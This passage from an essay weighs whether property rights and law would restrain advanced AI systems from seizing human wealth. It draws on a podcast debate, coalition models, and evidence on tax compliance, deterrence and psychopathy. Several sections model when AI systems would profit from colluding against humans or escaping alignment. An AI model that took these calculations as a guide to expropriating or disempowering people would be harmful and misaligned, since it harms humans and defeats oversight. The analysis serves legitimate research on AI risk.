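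His main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win a civil war if Alaska resisted. He thinks other Americans hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because seizing Alaska's wealth would destroy trust in property everywhere. Owners in Oregon would wonder whether their state was next. Even owners who felt safe would find less to buy, because other people would stop working and investing, and output would collapse as it did in Russia under War Communism.

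Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about this example on his AI safety podcast, AXRP, in the February 2026 episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Filan noted that Alaskans own guns and would make an invasion difficult, and that he could easily imagine himself in an Alaskan's position. Neither point would apply to humans who produced nothing in a world of far cleverer machines. AI systems would need some reason to imagine themselves in the humans' position.

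Assadi's reason is that AI systems become obsolete. Suppose the economy contains humans, who do no useful work, and three kinds of AI system: A, the weakest, then B and C. Filan suggested that the AI systems could exclude the humans as useless but keep the A systems, which are still useful. Assadi replied that the A systems will probably be useless one day too, and will still own their savings. If they help set a precedent for taking property from the useless, they put those savings at risk. The same reasoning applies to B and C for as long as AI keeps improving.

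This gives a selfish agent a reason to protect beings that can do nothing for it. It also answers part of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the farmer who takes eggs from his hens. The farmer's neighbour doesn't worry about his own goods, because he will never become a hen, but an AI system that expects newer models to overtake it can expect to end up in a position like the hens'.

However, the argument depends on how the AI systems describe the victims. Every system that expects a successor has good reason to reject a rule that the useless may lose their property, because the rule could later apply to it. Expecting to become obsolete is a much weaker reason to reject a rule that humans may lose their property, since that rule threatens no AI system and an agreement among the systems could expressly protect retired ones.

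### How much the fear would protect

Assadi gives no formula, but his argument implies one. An AI system will leave human property alone when

added chance of being next × its own holdings > its gain from the seizure.

Suppose a system owns 100 units of wealth and believes that seizing human property would raise its chance of later losing everything by 10 percentage points. The seizure then carries an expected loss of 10 units. The system would be worse off on average if it took 5 units from humans but better off if it took 50, so humans are less safe the more they own.

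Suppose the AI systems would divide any wealth seized from humans in proportion to what each system already owns. Every system would then be better off keeping humans protected only if the seizure raised its own chance of being next by more than human wealth divided by AI wealth.

| Human share of all wealth | Added chance of being next needed to protect it |
|---|---|
| 1% | Just over 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
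| 30% | 43% |
| 50% or more | Even certainty is not enough |

The most dangerous time would be a middle period, when AI systems are strong enough to take human property and humans still own most property. Before then, the systems would be too weak to try. Long afterwards, humans might own so little that robbing them would not be worth the alarm it would cause. Hanson pictures humans retired on a modest share of a very rich world, but that describes the later, safer period, and humans would have to get through the middle one first.

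The formula also explains why Assadi wants to give AI systems property. A system that owns nothing has nothing to lose from a precedent. Even a system that wanted only paperclips could work, save and buy paperclips, and would then have to weigh the risk of losing its savings in a revolution.

Other costs of a seizure would add to the left side. Humans might destroy valuable things before they lost, as insurgents often do. Other AI systems might work less or demand higher wages. Assadi relied on the second cost when Filan asked about AI systems so good that they would never become obsolete. In Filan's example, these systems make up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones make up the other 40%. The best systems might have nothing to fear from the precedent, but robbing humans could provoke the weaker ones into something like a general strike.

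Filan answered that the best systems could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their computers first, though Filan thought that would depend on how well their owners had protected the hardware. Assadi also argued that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap models for simple, repetitive work, so the victors would have to build more of them, which would make a massacre less profitable. This need would protect humans only if the best systems could not build replacements that were content to work for robbers.

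A system's choice also depends on how soon it expects to become obsolete. Suppose it values each year at 95% of the one before. If its own property could be taken in ten years, a loss of 100 counts as about 60 today, and a 10% chance of that loss counts as about 6, so taking 5 now would still leave it worse off. If the danger is 30 years away, the same chance counts as only about 2, and taking 5 would leave it better off. Rapid progress could therefore make AI systems more reluctant to take others' property, as long as no single system got far ahead of the rest.

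Smaller seizures would frighten AI systems less. A special tax on idle wealth might bring a system the same 5 while adding only two percentage points to the danger, for an expected loss of 2. Assadi accepted in the interview that partial expropriation can be economically rational, citing Thomas Jefferson's plan for the Cherokees' land. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, with some people losing their property. His argument mainly gives reason to doubt that humans would lose everything.

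### Where the seizures would stop

Assadi's case also requires that AI systems have no better rule to switch to. He considers three alternatives, which would limit property to a single superintelligence, to agents with superhuman ability to coordinate, or to AI systems. The last would suit an alliance of machines against humans.

The AI researcher Katja Grace examined that danger in an earlier version of the argument, which she wrote after first doubting Hanson's claim that law could protect people from superintelligent robots. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to take the victim's side in any smaller fight, so a strong agent that attacks a weak one faces a coalition stronger than itself. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over members who hold most of the group's power before somebody alerts the rest. If each agent the plotters approached had an independent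 1% chance of reporting them, the plot would stay secret 37% of the time if they approached 100 agents, and less than 1% of the time if they approached 500.

Grace added that the robbers would then belong to a smaller group with a record of successful robbery, and many of them could become the next target. She thought that compassion also restrains people, but these two obstacles don't depend on it. They also don't depend on the victims having any power, as long as power is widely spread among everyone else. Three agents that together were as strong as all the rest could plot far more easily than millions could.

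A clear dividing line between humans and AI systems would weaken both obstacles. If every AI system expected the others to side with AI systems, those plotting to rob humans would have little need to recruit in secret. Robbing humans might also look like a special case, which would give the robbers less reason to expect another round of robbery. Grace therefore hoped for a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures, and warned against giving humans and AI systems separate laws.

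The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin have studied when such a series of seizures would stop. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) models societies whose institutions cannot make political commitments binding. In the model, a coalition can rule only if it is strong enough to defeat any rival and no smaller group within it can break away and rule alone. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) finds that under majority rule, coalitions of three can last but coalitions of two generally cannot.

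Suppose that two AI systems have power of 50 and 40, humans have 20, and any group with more than half of the remaining power can expel the others. If the two systems expel the humans, the stronger one holds 50 of the remaining 90 and can then expel the weaker, so the weaker system wants the humans to stay. The weaker member of any other pair would face the same risk, and no party starts with more than half of the power, so all three remain.

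Now suppose that three AI systems have strengths of 50, 40 and 30, and that humans have a strength of only 5. The systems can expel the humans from the law's protection and stop there. If two systems then expelled the third, the stronger of the two could expel the other, so the weaker one refuses to take part. In this case, the fear of being expelled next keeps the peace among the systems, and it also lets them rob humans without putting their own protection at risk.

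The example leaves out production, so it is harsher than Assadi's world, where any seizure frightens investors. But it shows that one robbery doesn't have to lead to another. Humans need some power of their own to be safe here, though not necessarily much. In the first example, any amount above 10 would be enough.

Assadi doubts that AI systems would all unite against humans. He argues that most natural divisions of the world never lead to war, and that the wars that do occur rarely aim at extermination. Future alliances might include both humans and machines. He also thinks that denying AI systems rights would make the line between them and humans more obvious, as slavery did between groups of people. In 1804, after the revolution of enslaved people in Haiti, its new ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there. This danger is a good reason not to write the line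 into law, though it would still be easy to see because AI systems and humans differ in speed, bodies and the ability to copy themselves.

A seizure might also begin without an alliance. Filan imagined that each AI system had a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, even if doing so was unwise, and that the first seizure would give the rest less reason to hold back. With 100 such systems acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 39%. Assadi called this somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police one another. They would have to do so quickly enough to convince everyone that the old rule still held.

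### Agents that need not guess

Assadi's argument would fail if there were a single superintelligence, because it would have nobody to fear. He acknowledges that a system that could kill humans and build everything it needed by itself would have no practical reason to spare their property. His argument therefore depends on AI progress being gradual enough to leave many systems with different abilities.

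Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster, at 5–10%. The model he uses depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Improvement accelerates if that number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that the recent figure is above one. He lowers his estimate because an explosion would happen too fast for anyone to add many new chips, and because the AI would have to produce all its own data. He calls the data behind such estimates extremely noisy, so the 5–10% is a personal judgement.

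Even without an explosion, his argument might fail, because it also needs a period in which AI systems do some work better than humans and depend on humans for other work, so that they acquire savings and business partners under human law. Examples like his from around the start of 2026, such as models that struggled to book flights, date quickly. If the period of mixed abilities lasted only a few months, AI systems might enter the next period with little to lose.

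The other alternative, in which only the best coordinators have property, is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect if several AI systems of similar ability exist. Such systems might merge, build a joint successor or inspect one another's minds. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests they might also redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

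Even imperfect inspection could leave humans exposed, because it would reduce an agent's added chance of being the next target. If it cut that chance by nine tenths in the earlier example, the expected loss would fall from 10 to 1, and taking 5 from humans would bring a net gain.

Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque, even to themselves. He also considers "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door that a less skilled party could not find. In the interview he said he saw no point in merging minds, since nobody used the existing technique of averaging two models for any practical purpose. Simulation seemed more useful to him. Before starting a business with somebody, he would like to run a thousand simulations to see whether that person would defraud him.

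These replies suggest that coordination would be imperfect, but not that it would be too poor to matter. Assadi's own point about obsolescence is a better defence. An AI system that can inspect its present partners' intentions still cannot learn what future models will do to it once it is out of date. To remove that fear, today's systems would have to bind systems that nobody has built yet. A successor they built together could do this if it stayed in control permanently, so it threatens Assadi's argument more than inspection alone does.

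Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give ordinary mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice vote by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the power, although nobody could say on which day or under what new constitution.

The prediction is surely right about that city. But the mice own most of the city and govern it, so the humans gain a great deal by ignoring the law. In Assadi's scenario, humans would eventually own a small share and govern nobody. The mice also never earned or bought anything under the rules the human residents used among themselves, so a resident who saw the mice robbed could infer little about the safety of his own house. The city is a fair warning about the period when humans still own most of the world and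 AI systems do most of the work, but a poorer guide to a time when humans own 1% of a mixed economy.

### Ants, pigs and the ice-cream seller

Filan objected that Alaska and similar examples compare humans with other humans, whereas AI systems might see humans as humans see animals. Assadi answered with Grace's point that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if people could explain the job and offer them a wage. People do not trade with ants, on this view, because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas humans and AI systems can already talk to each other.

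This explains why ants are outside the economy without assuming that the strong always rob the weak. Filan replied that humans might lack some other ability that AI systems considered essential. Ants can't understand a joint-stock company, and humans might be just as unable to understand how AI systems do business.

Assadi responded with the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man almost certainly does not understand Amazon's corporate structure or internal software, and perhaps ten years of lessons would not help. Yet Amazon does not take his business from him. He can take part in the kinds of commerce he does understand, provided that he and Amazon belong to the same system of property.

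The example of Amazon and the ice-cream seller counts against the claim that a gap in sophistication is enough to put somebody outside the law. We can learn little from it about a gap in power, because the same police and courts can restrain both of them. A closer comparison would be a beach where Amazon also owned the courts and the police, and where no other company or customer cared what happened to the seller.

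Filan then said that animals such as pigs seem to grasp something like "don't kill me", but humans do not extend even that protection to them. Assadi replied that animals do not respect the rule themselves, since pigs and cattle sometimes kill people. Filan pointed out that Assadi's argument never depended on the weak behaving well. By Assadi's logic, humans should spare pigs so that future AI systems will spare humans, but humans still kill pigs.

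Assadi answered that most people have never thought about how future AI systems might judge them, but AI systems will know that later models are coming. However, people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat.

Filan had the stronger argument here. His example of people eating pigs is the closest the interview comes to a real test of whether expecting to be weaker one day makes the strong more merciful, and so far it mostly has not. The test is loose, though, because a person who gives up bacon has almost no effect on what machines will do decades later, while an AI system that joined in robbing humans would help set the rule for its own successors. Eating a pig also doesn't damage any shared practice of respecting pigs' lives, since none exists, whereas humans and AI systems could have a shared practice of respecting property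 if they started early enough.

The two men also discussed whether AI systems might make a leap in coordination as great as the invention of language. Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every such ability, but agreed that it would be equally strange if exactly one leap remained. As long as several remain, AI systems that have made one leap can still fear those that will make the next, and Assadi's argument still holds. After the last leap, Assadi would have to rely on the threat of a general strike. He also suggested that humans might upgrade themselves to keep up, but Filan expected AI systems to be easier to upgrade, since their makers could design them for it.

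### When rulers accept their own laws

AI systems might also keep humans under the law because they benefit from human effort. In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) ask why an elite that controls the means of violence would accept the laws it imposes on everyone else. In their model, everyone chooses how much effort to make and shares in the benefits. Ordinary people who make too little effort lose the cooperation of others and are punished. Members of the elite who do the same lose only the cooperation, unless the elite makes its own members punishable too.

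The elite can gain by binding itself in this way. If its members must work harder, cooperation becomes more valuable, and ordinary people work harder so as not to lose it. Their extra effort makes cooperation more valuable again, and so on. When every member of the elite makes one more unit of effort, each gets back

*aE* / (1 − *d*(1 − *a*)*N*).

Here *a* is the elite's share of the population, and *d* is the value of the next period compared with this one. *E* is the extra benefit from one more unit of effort by the elite, and *N* is the extra benefit from one more unit by ordinary people. The extra unit is worth contributing if the result exceeds 1, the effort it takes. When the prospect of losing cooperation is not enough to keep members of the elite making that effort, they do better by submitting to punishment.

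If the elite is 20% of the population, *d* is 0.9, *E* is 2 and *N* is 1, the elite gets back 0.4/0.28, or about 1.43, so it gains by working harder. If ordinary people's extra effort produced nothing, *N* would be 0, the return would fall to 0.4, and the elite would prefer its privileges. Humans whose work had become worthless would be in the same position as those ordinary people.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also found that an elite with greater power to punish accepts less equality, because it can already force people to do much of the work that it would otherwise have to encourage. Very capable AI systems could probably coerce humans more effectively than any past ruler. A larger elite accepts more equality, because more of the benefit of its effort goes to its own members. If AI systems were 90% of the population, their return in the example would be 1.8 even with *N* at 0, so they would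 want a law that bound AI systems. Humans would share in the benefits only because the model spreads them over everyone, and real AI systems might be able to keep the benefits for themselves.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's reason for protecting the weak therefore lasts only while the weak have something to contribute. Assadi's could last longer, because it is based on AI systems' fear of one another. Neither reason gives humans much security against an elite that no longer needs them and can reliably tell which of its own members are safe.

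### Lawful ruin and the need for enforcers

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for living safely with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans in a wide range of fields. They doubted that trade would protect humans for long. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage that would have kept them all employed would not have paid for their feed. AI systems might also gain by getting rid of humans to make room for better trading partners.

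They also described a danger that would remain even if AI systems never broke the law. A much cleverer trader could manipulate people into bad decisions, sell them addictive substances or change what they wanted. Humans who lost 2% of their wealth each year through bad bargains would have about 13% left after a century. No single sale would look like a seizure, so an AI system need not see any of them as a threat to its own property.

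Assadi's point about obsolescence helps a little here, although he does not apply it to fraud. An ageing AI system could also expect newer ones to outwit it, and might support laws against manipulation to protect itself. Human law already forbids some bargains even when both sides agree to them, and Calabresi and Melamed call an entitlement "inalienable" if its owner may not sell it. Humans could make part of their wealth inalienable. But a court would have to recognise manipulation too subtle for its victims to notice, and human judges might not be able to.

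Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the same difficulty about enforcement in general. Some AI systems might never adopt cooperative values in any environment, and one with harmful goals could behave well until it was powerful. Somebody would have to stop such systems from gaining power. Even if progress were gradual, humans and narrow AI tools would eventually be too weak to do this, so the enforcers would have to be advanced AI systems with the right values. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that if developers could build those reliably, safe design would protect humans even without a plan for legal integration. They therefore think work on safe design should come first.

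They are right that strong enforcers are needed, but they go too far in requiring all of them to have good values. Kant's devils could in principle police one another from self-interest, and Assadi's AI systems might do so to protect their own savings. But self-interested enforcers would defend humans only while joining the robbers would endanger the enforcers more than it would benefit them. Having some trustworthy systems would make the arrangement safer, and building enough of them to make robbery too risky could be much easier than making every AI system trustworthy.

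Assadi thinks that property rights would encourage companies to build such systems. A company that could not keep an AI system's wages would want to train one that chose to repay its training costs. Filan objected that a company able to do that could train the system to do whatever the company wanted, which would leave little need for property rights. Assadi agreed that his proposal would be pointless if such training were certain to work forever. He expects the first systems to be easy to align, but later ones to drift from their makers' values as people and machines copy and modify them. The enforcers could drift too, so while the early ones were still trustworthy, humans would need to establish a working law and AI systems would need to acquire savings under it.

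## How far human order rests on conscience and how far on penalties

Hanson and Assadi both argued from human examples. How well these examples apply to artificial agents depends on why humans obey the law. They are weak evidence about an agent without a conscience if people obey mainly because they think the law is right, but much better evidence if people obey mainly because somebody is watching and can punish them. "Conscience" here includes guilt, a sense of duty and the belief that an authority deserves obedience.

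### Asking people why they obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler used a survey to test the idea that people obey the law out of self-interest. For the study reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990), interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked respondents how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked how likely respondents thought they were to get caught, whether they thought the acts were wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts.

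Tyler later summarised the results in *Obeying the Law in America*, writing that moral disapproval of the act had the strongest influence on obedience, followed by the legitimacy of the authorities and then the risk of punishment. He also cites a review of research on American drug use in which the perceived risk of punishment accounted for only about 5% of the differences between people.

He found that people care about how officials treat them as well as about the outcome. Chicago's traffic judges often dismissed a case as soon as the driver turned up, reasoning that coming to court was punishment enough. The drivers paid nothing but left angry because they had wanted a hearing, whereas an agent moved only by consequences would have been pleased with the result.

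These results count against the view that people obey only from fear, but they don't show what would happen if there were nothing to fear. Everyone in the study lived in a city with police. Suppose they all thought a burglar had about a 30% chance of arrest. Their estimates of the risk would then differ too little to explain who became a burglar, even if burglary would rise sharply once the risk fell to zero.

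The answers were also self-reports, and people who think shoplifting is wrong may be less willing to admit to it. In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, an admiring review of Tyler's book, Hamilton (1991) warned that Tyler's causal models were theories and that other models might fit the same data. The best evidence of cause and effect came from repeated interviews, but these had the smallest samples and most needed replication. Hamilton also suspected that Tyler's account might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies, because free speech may not win over citizens who are short of food.

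Later research has not settled whether fair treatment makes people more cooperative or obedient. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* accepts that people who think procedures are fair also tend to think the authorities are legitimate, but finds little evidence that efforts to police more fairly substantially increase cooperation. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, found similarly little evidence that such efforts reduce crime. They did find encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that some kinds of community policing improve citizens' opinions of the police. They value fair treatment for its own sake, but expect it to have only modest effects on obedience.

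### Taxes that the authorities can and cannot see

Tax records are better evidence than interviews because auditors can compare what people declared with what they owed. They also seem at first to be strong evidence of conscience.

Suppose a taxpayer hides income to avoid 100 in tax. The chance of an audit is 1%, an audit always finds the income, and a taxpayer who is caught owes the tax plus a penalty of 75% of it. Evasion saves 100 and costs 0.01 × 175 = 1.75 on average. By Becker's rule, this penalty would deter a risk-neutral taxpayer only if the chance of detection were above 57%. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to be more than 99 times the tax.

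Yet Americans pay about 85% of their federal taxes voluntarily and on time, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Conscience and misjudged risk explain less of this than they would if the chance of being caught were only the 1% audit rate. For most income the chance is higher, because employers tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, what they paid each worker, and a computer can spot a false wage claim without an audit. Nobody sends the IRS such a report when a plumber is paid in cash.

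The IRS estimates how much income people misreport by how visible it is. Its latest figures are for 2022.

| Kind of income | What the IRS learns from others | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | The employer reports the pay and withholds tax from it | 1% |
| Pensions, interest and dividends | The payer reports most of it | 6% |
| Capital gains and partnership income | Others report some of it | 15% |
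| Sole traders' profits, farm income and rent | Others report little or nothing | 55% |

Honest reporting of wages is therefore almost no evidence of conscience, because cheating would usually fail. Honest reporting of cash income would be better evidence, but it is much less common.

A Danish experiment largely answers the objection that the table could mislead if dishonest people choose to become sole traders. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) covers a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. People had hidden about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others reported to the authority, and roughly 40% of the income that nobody else reported.

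The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen people letters threatening an audit. Those people declared more of the income that only they could report, but the letters didn't change how they reported income the authority already knew about. Since chance decided who got a letter, differences in character can't explain the effect. The authority already knows about most Danish income, so Danes as a whole evade little, even though many of them cheat where they can.

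Misreporting is not necessarily deliberate, since tax forms confuse people. The American figures also rest partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), puts federal losses from fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, well below the $696 billion that Americans failed to pay on time in 2022. The two estimates use different methods, but mistakes and late payment probably account for a good part of the difference.

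It is harder to explain why people report as much as 45% of the income that the IRS has little means of checking. Conscience may be one reason, but people may also overestimate the chance of an audit, or worry that a bank deposit or a resentful former employee will give them away. To separate these motives, researchers studied a tax in Bavaria that nobody enforced.

### A tax that nobody enforced

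German Protestants owe their local church district a small annual tax, which in the area studied was 5 to 100 euros, depending on income. The church asks members to work out what they owe and send it in. It may legally check their payments against their income-tax records, which would expose every evader, but at the time of the study it had never done so. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) compares the payments with those records.

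Of the 35,603 taxpayers in the trial, 21% had paid at least what they legally owed, according to *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy trials. The other 79% had paid too little, and 92% of those, or nearly three quarters of all the taxpayers, had paid nothing.

Payments barely changed when a letter told some members that nobody would audit them, so those who did pay were not just mistaken about the risk. Many members also paid the exact amount they owed, to the euro. Dwenger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these members felt a duty to obey the law, since a generous person might give more and someone trying to ease their guilt might give less.

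The evaders behaved much more like Holmes's bad man. Letters announcing a possible audit made them pay more, but had little effect on members who were already paying in full. One especially effective version warned of a 50% chance of an audit for anyone who paid 10 euros or less, and promised no audit for anyone who paid more. A purely calculating person who owed 60 euros would respond by paying slightly more than 10. Moral appeals and information about what other people paid had little effect.

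Offers of a prize or public recognition led previous donors to give more but made evaders slightly more likely to evade, perhaps because a reward made the tax look voluntary. A legal system that covers both kinds of agent might therefore need to avoid incentives that encourage one kind but give the other an excuse to evade.

The church tax may understate conscience, though. Fewer than 9% of members attended services, and it is easy to ignore a demand for a few euros from a church you never visit. Lost wallets provide stronger evidence of conscience. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Cohn and colleagues (2019) had research assistants hand in over 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it did. A selfish agent would have kept the money and thrown away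 the empty wallets. People seem to have found it worse to steal from a particular person than to fail to help one, and a tax authority can't rely on that feeling.

### Why certain punishment deters more than severe punishment

Later reviews support Becker's observation that a higher chance of conviction deters people more than a harsher sentence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much better than the severity of the sentence, and he saw little reason to expect that making long sentences longer would deter much more crime. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher penalties.

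Becker thought offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence because they like risk, but impatience could also be the reason. Suppose that a burglar cares about each year only 70% as much as the one before. A ten-year sentence is then 3.24 times as bad for him as a one-year sentence, and a 20-year sentence is 3.33 times as bad. Doubling the sentence from ten years to 20 therefore adds less than 3% to his expected loss, while doubling the chance of conviction doubles it.

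A patient artificial agent could respond quite differently. If it valued each year at 99% of the one before, losing computing power for ten years would be 9.6 times as bad for it as losing it for the first year alone, and losing it for 20 years would be 18.2 times as bad. Longer penalties would then deter it almost in proportion to their length. The finding that severity matters little may therefore reflect human impatience, and a court could perhaps control a patient machine with fewer inspections and heavier sanctions, provided the machine had enough for the court to take.

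The importance of certainty of punishment became clear in Denmark in September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested the police force. Johannes Andenaes, a Norwegian legal scholar, reports in *Punishment and Deterrence* (1974) that robberies in Copenhagen rose from around ten a month to around a hundred, while fraud and embezzlement, in which the victim usually knows who did it, rose little.

An occupied country in wartime is not a clean experiment, and many of the robbers may have been criminals before. But the pattern fits the tax results, since people offended much more where the chance of identification had collapsed. Still, a hundred robberies a month in a city of several hundred thousand means that almost nobody took up robbery, although for some months there was hardly anyone to stop robbers. Habit, conscience and the fear that victims would fight back must have restrained most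 of the others.

### Who pays for the punishing

Economists have used public-goods games to study who will bear the cost of enforcing a rule. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter described the best-known version in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). In each round, four students received 20 tokens each and could put any number of them into a common fund. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a contributor lost 0.6 on every token while the group received 1.6. Each student ended with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, but only 20 if all four kept everything.

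In some rounds, students could also pay to punish one another after seeing who had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Contributing nothing saved a student 12 tokens, so the others together had to spend more than four tokens on punishment to make it unprofitable.

About 84% of the 240 students in the experiment punished somebody at least once, even though they never met the same person twice and so could not profit from punishing a free rider. A purely selfish student would not have punished anyone, and other selfish students, knowing this, would have contributed nothing. About 39% of students contributed all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while about 59% contributed none in the last round without it.

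The game shows that penalties can make selfish people cooperate, but the people who imposed them were willing to lose money to do so. Fehr and Gächter thought the main reason was anger at free riders. Anger is not quite conscience, but an agent that cares only about consequences would have neither. A population of such agents would need selfish reasons to punish, like those of Hadfield and Weingast's buyers.

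Anger also does harm. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, but kept each group together for ten rounds. Students who could punish contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and fewer than six in Athens. In some cities, students often punished people who had contributed more than they had, apparently in revenge for earlier punishment or out of dislike for do-gooders.

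This kind of punishment was more common in societies where the rule of law was weak and people thought it more acceptable to dodge taxes or fares. The comparison can't establish which came first, but it does show that the power to punish is not enough, even among humans, if people disagree about who deserves punishment. Artificial agents without resentment might have an advantage because they would not waste tokens on revenge. They would still need a public standard for when punishment was worth spending tokens on.

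### People with little conscience

People with marked psychopathic traits are the closest human example of legal subjects who lack moral feeling. They feel little guilt or empathy, and many deceive and exploit others. Clinicians usually measure these traits with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which scores people from 0 to 40. A score of 30 is the common threshold for psychopathy.

Psychopaths are rare in the general population. Hare's often-quoted estimates for North America are about 1% of the general population and 15–25% of prisoners. Jeremy Coid and colleagues found lower figures in two British studies in 2009. In the household study, about 0.6% of people met the threshold on a shorter version of Hare's checklist. In the prison study, which used the full checklist, 7.7% of men and 1.9% of women did. The household study covered only 638 people, so 0.6% is about four people.

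*Psychopathy and Recidivism*, a 1998 review by James Hemphill, Robert Hare and Stephen Wong, found that former prisoners with these traits were also about three times as likely as others to reoffend within a year of release. A weak conscience thus seems to make punishment less effective.

Estimates of how many people with psychopathic traits stay within the law differ widely. If 0.6% of the roughly 45 million adults in England and Wales had these traits, that would be 270,000 people. About 6,400 people, or 8% of some 80,000 male prisoners, would be in prison, leaving more than 97% out of prison at any given time. Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman, in *The Criminal Psychopath* (2011), did a similar calculation with American percentages and concluded that about 93% of psychopathic men in the United States were in prison or jail, on probation or on parole. The results differ partly because supervision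 covers far more people than prison does, but mainly because both calculations multiply large populations by small and uncertain percentages. Neither settles whether law can usually restrain a person who feels no guilt.

The comparison with artificial agents has other faults, and they don't all bias it the same way. The checklist gives points for past crimes as well as for coldness, which guarantees some of the link with reoffending. It also gives points for impulsiveness. In an experiment by Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986), psychopathic prisoners were worse than other prisoners at learning which responses would lose them money when they could also win some. They lacked conscience and were also poor at the calculation that is supposed to replace it, so an artificial agent that foresaw penalties accurately might keep the law better than they do.

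Psychopaths are in some ways easier to control than machines might be. Each has one body, which can't be in two places and will eventually die, and none is much stronger than the police. They are also a small minority among people who report crimes, give evidence and serve on juries, often to their own disadvantage. The study of psychopathy therefore bears on Holmes's bad man, who obeys the law only to avoid penalties, but not on Kant's nation of devils, in which everyone is selfish.

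### If taxpayers cared only about consequences

American tax figures can be used to estimate roughly how much compliance would survive if every taxpayer lost their conscience and nothing else changed. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, an analysis by a budget watchdog, attributes $179 billion of the tax that individuals underreported in 2022 to income with little or no outside reporting. People misreported about 55% of that income. If the tax lost rises in proportion to the share misreported, misreporting all of it would have cost about $325 billion.

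The extra loss is about $146 billion, or roughly 3% of the federal tax Americans owed, so the share paid voluntarily and on time would have fallen from 85% to about 82%. It would probably have fallen somewhat further, because calculating taxpayers would also hide more of the income that others report only in part, but most of the money would still have come in.

That supports Hanson's view that monitoring and enforcement do more than sympathy to keep the peace among strangers. But income tax is a favourable case for his view, because someone other than the taxpayer usually keeps a record. In a Bavarian case where nobody checked, about four in five people underpaid. Robbery and violence often leave no record either, and what happened in Copenhagen suggests that most people refrain from them even when the police are gone. We could expect agents moved only by consequences to match human behaviour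 where breaches are detected and the penalty outweighs the gain, and to behave much worse than humans elsewhere.

The estimate also assumes that employers, auditors and judges stay as they are. If they too cared only about consequences, they would need a selfish motive to make the reports on which the system depends. Employers have such a motive to report wages, because doing so reduces their own taxable profit, even though the worker would prefer that they report less to the IRS. A plumber paid in cash and his customer both gain by not reporting the payment, the customer through a lower price. Artificial agents could likewise keep honest records of their dealings if at least one party to each deal gained by reporting it and could not be paid more to stay silent.

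## Companies, conquered peoples and animals as comparisons

The taxpayers, prisoners and students in these studies differed in conscience, but they all had human minds, and none was stronger than the state. To see what happens when those conditions change, writers on both sides turn to companies, which have no conscience of their own; conquered peoples, who lacked power; and animals, whose minds are not human. A comparison is useful if it changes one required trait, keeps the others roughly the same, and shows whether order lasted.

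### Artificial persons that already exist

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. In 1897 Britain's highest court held that Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, did not owe the debts of the failed company he had founded, although he held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. A company can go bankrupt, but it cannot feel guilt or go to prison.

Courts restrain companies mainly through financial penalties. Under American law, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a Texas Law Review study, lists possible penalties that include fines, payments to victims and loss of the charter that gives the company its legal existence. Prosecutors can also charge the employees and officers.

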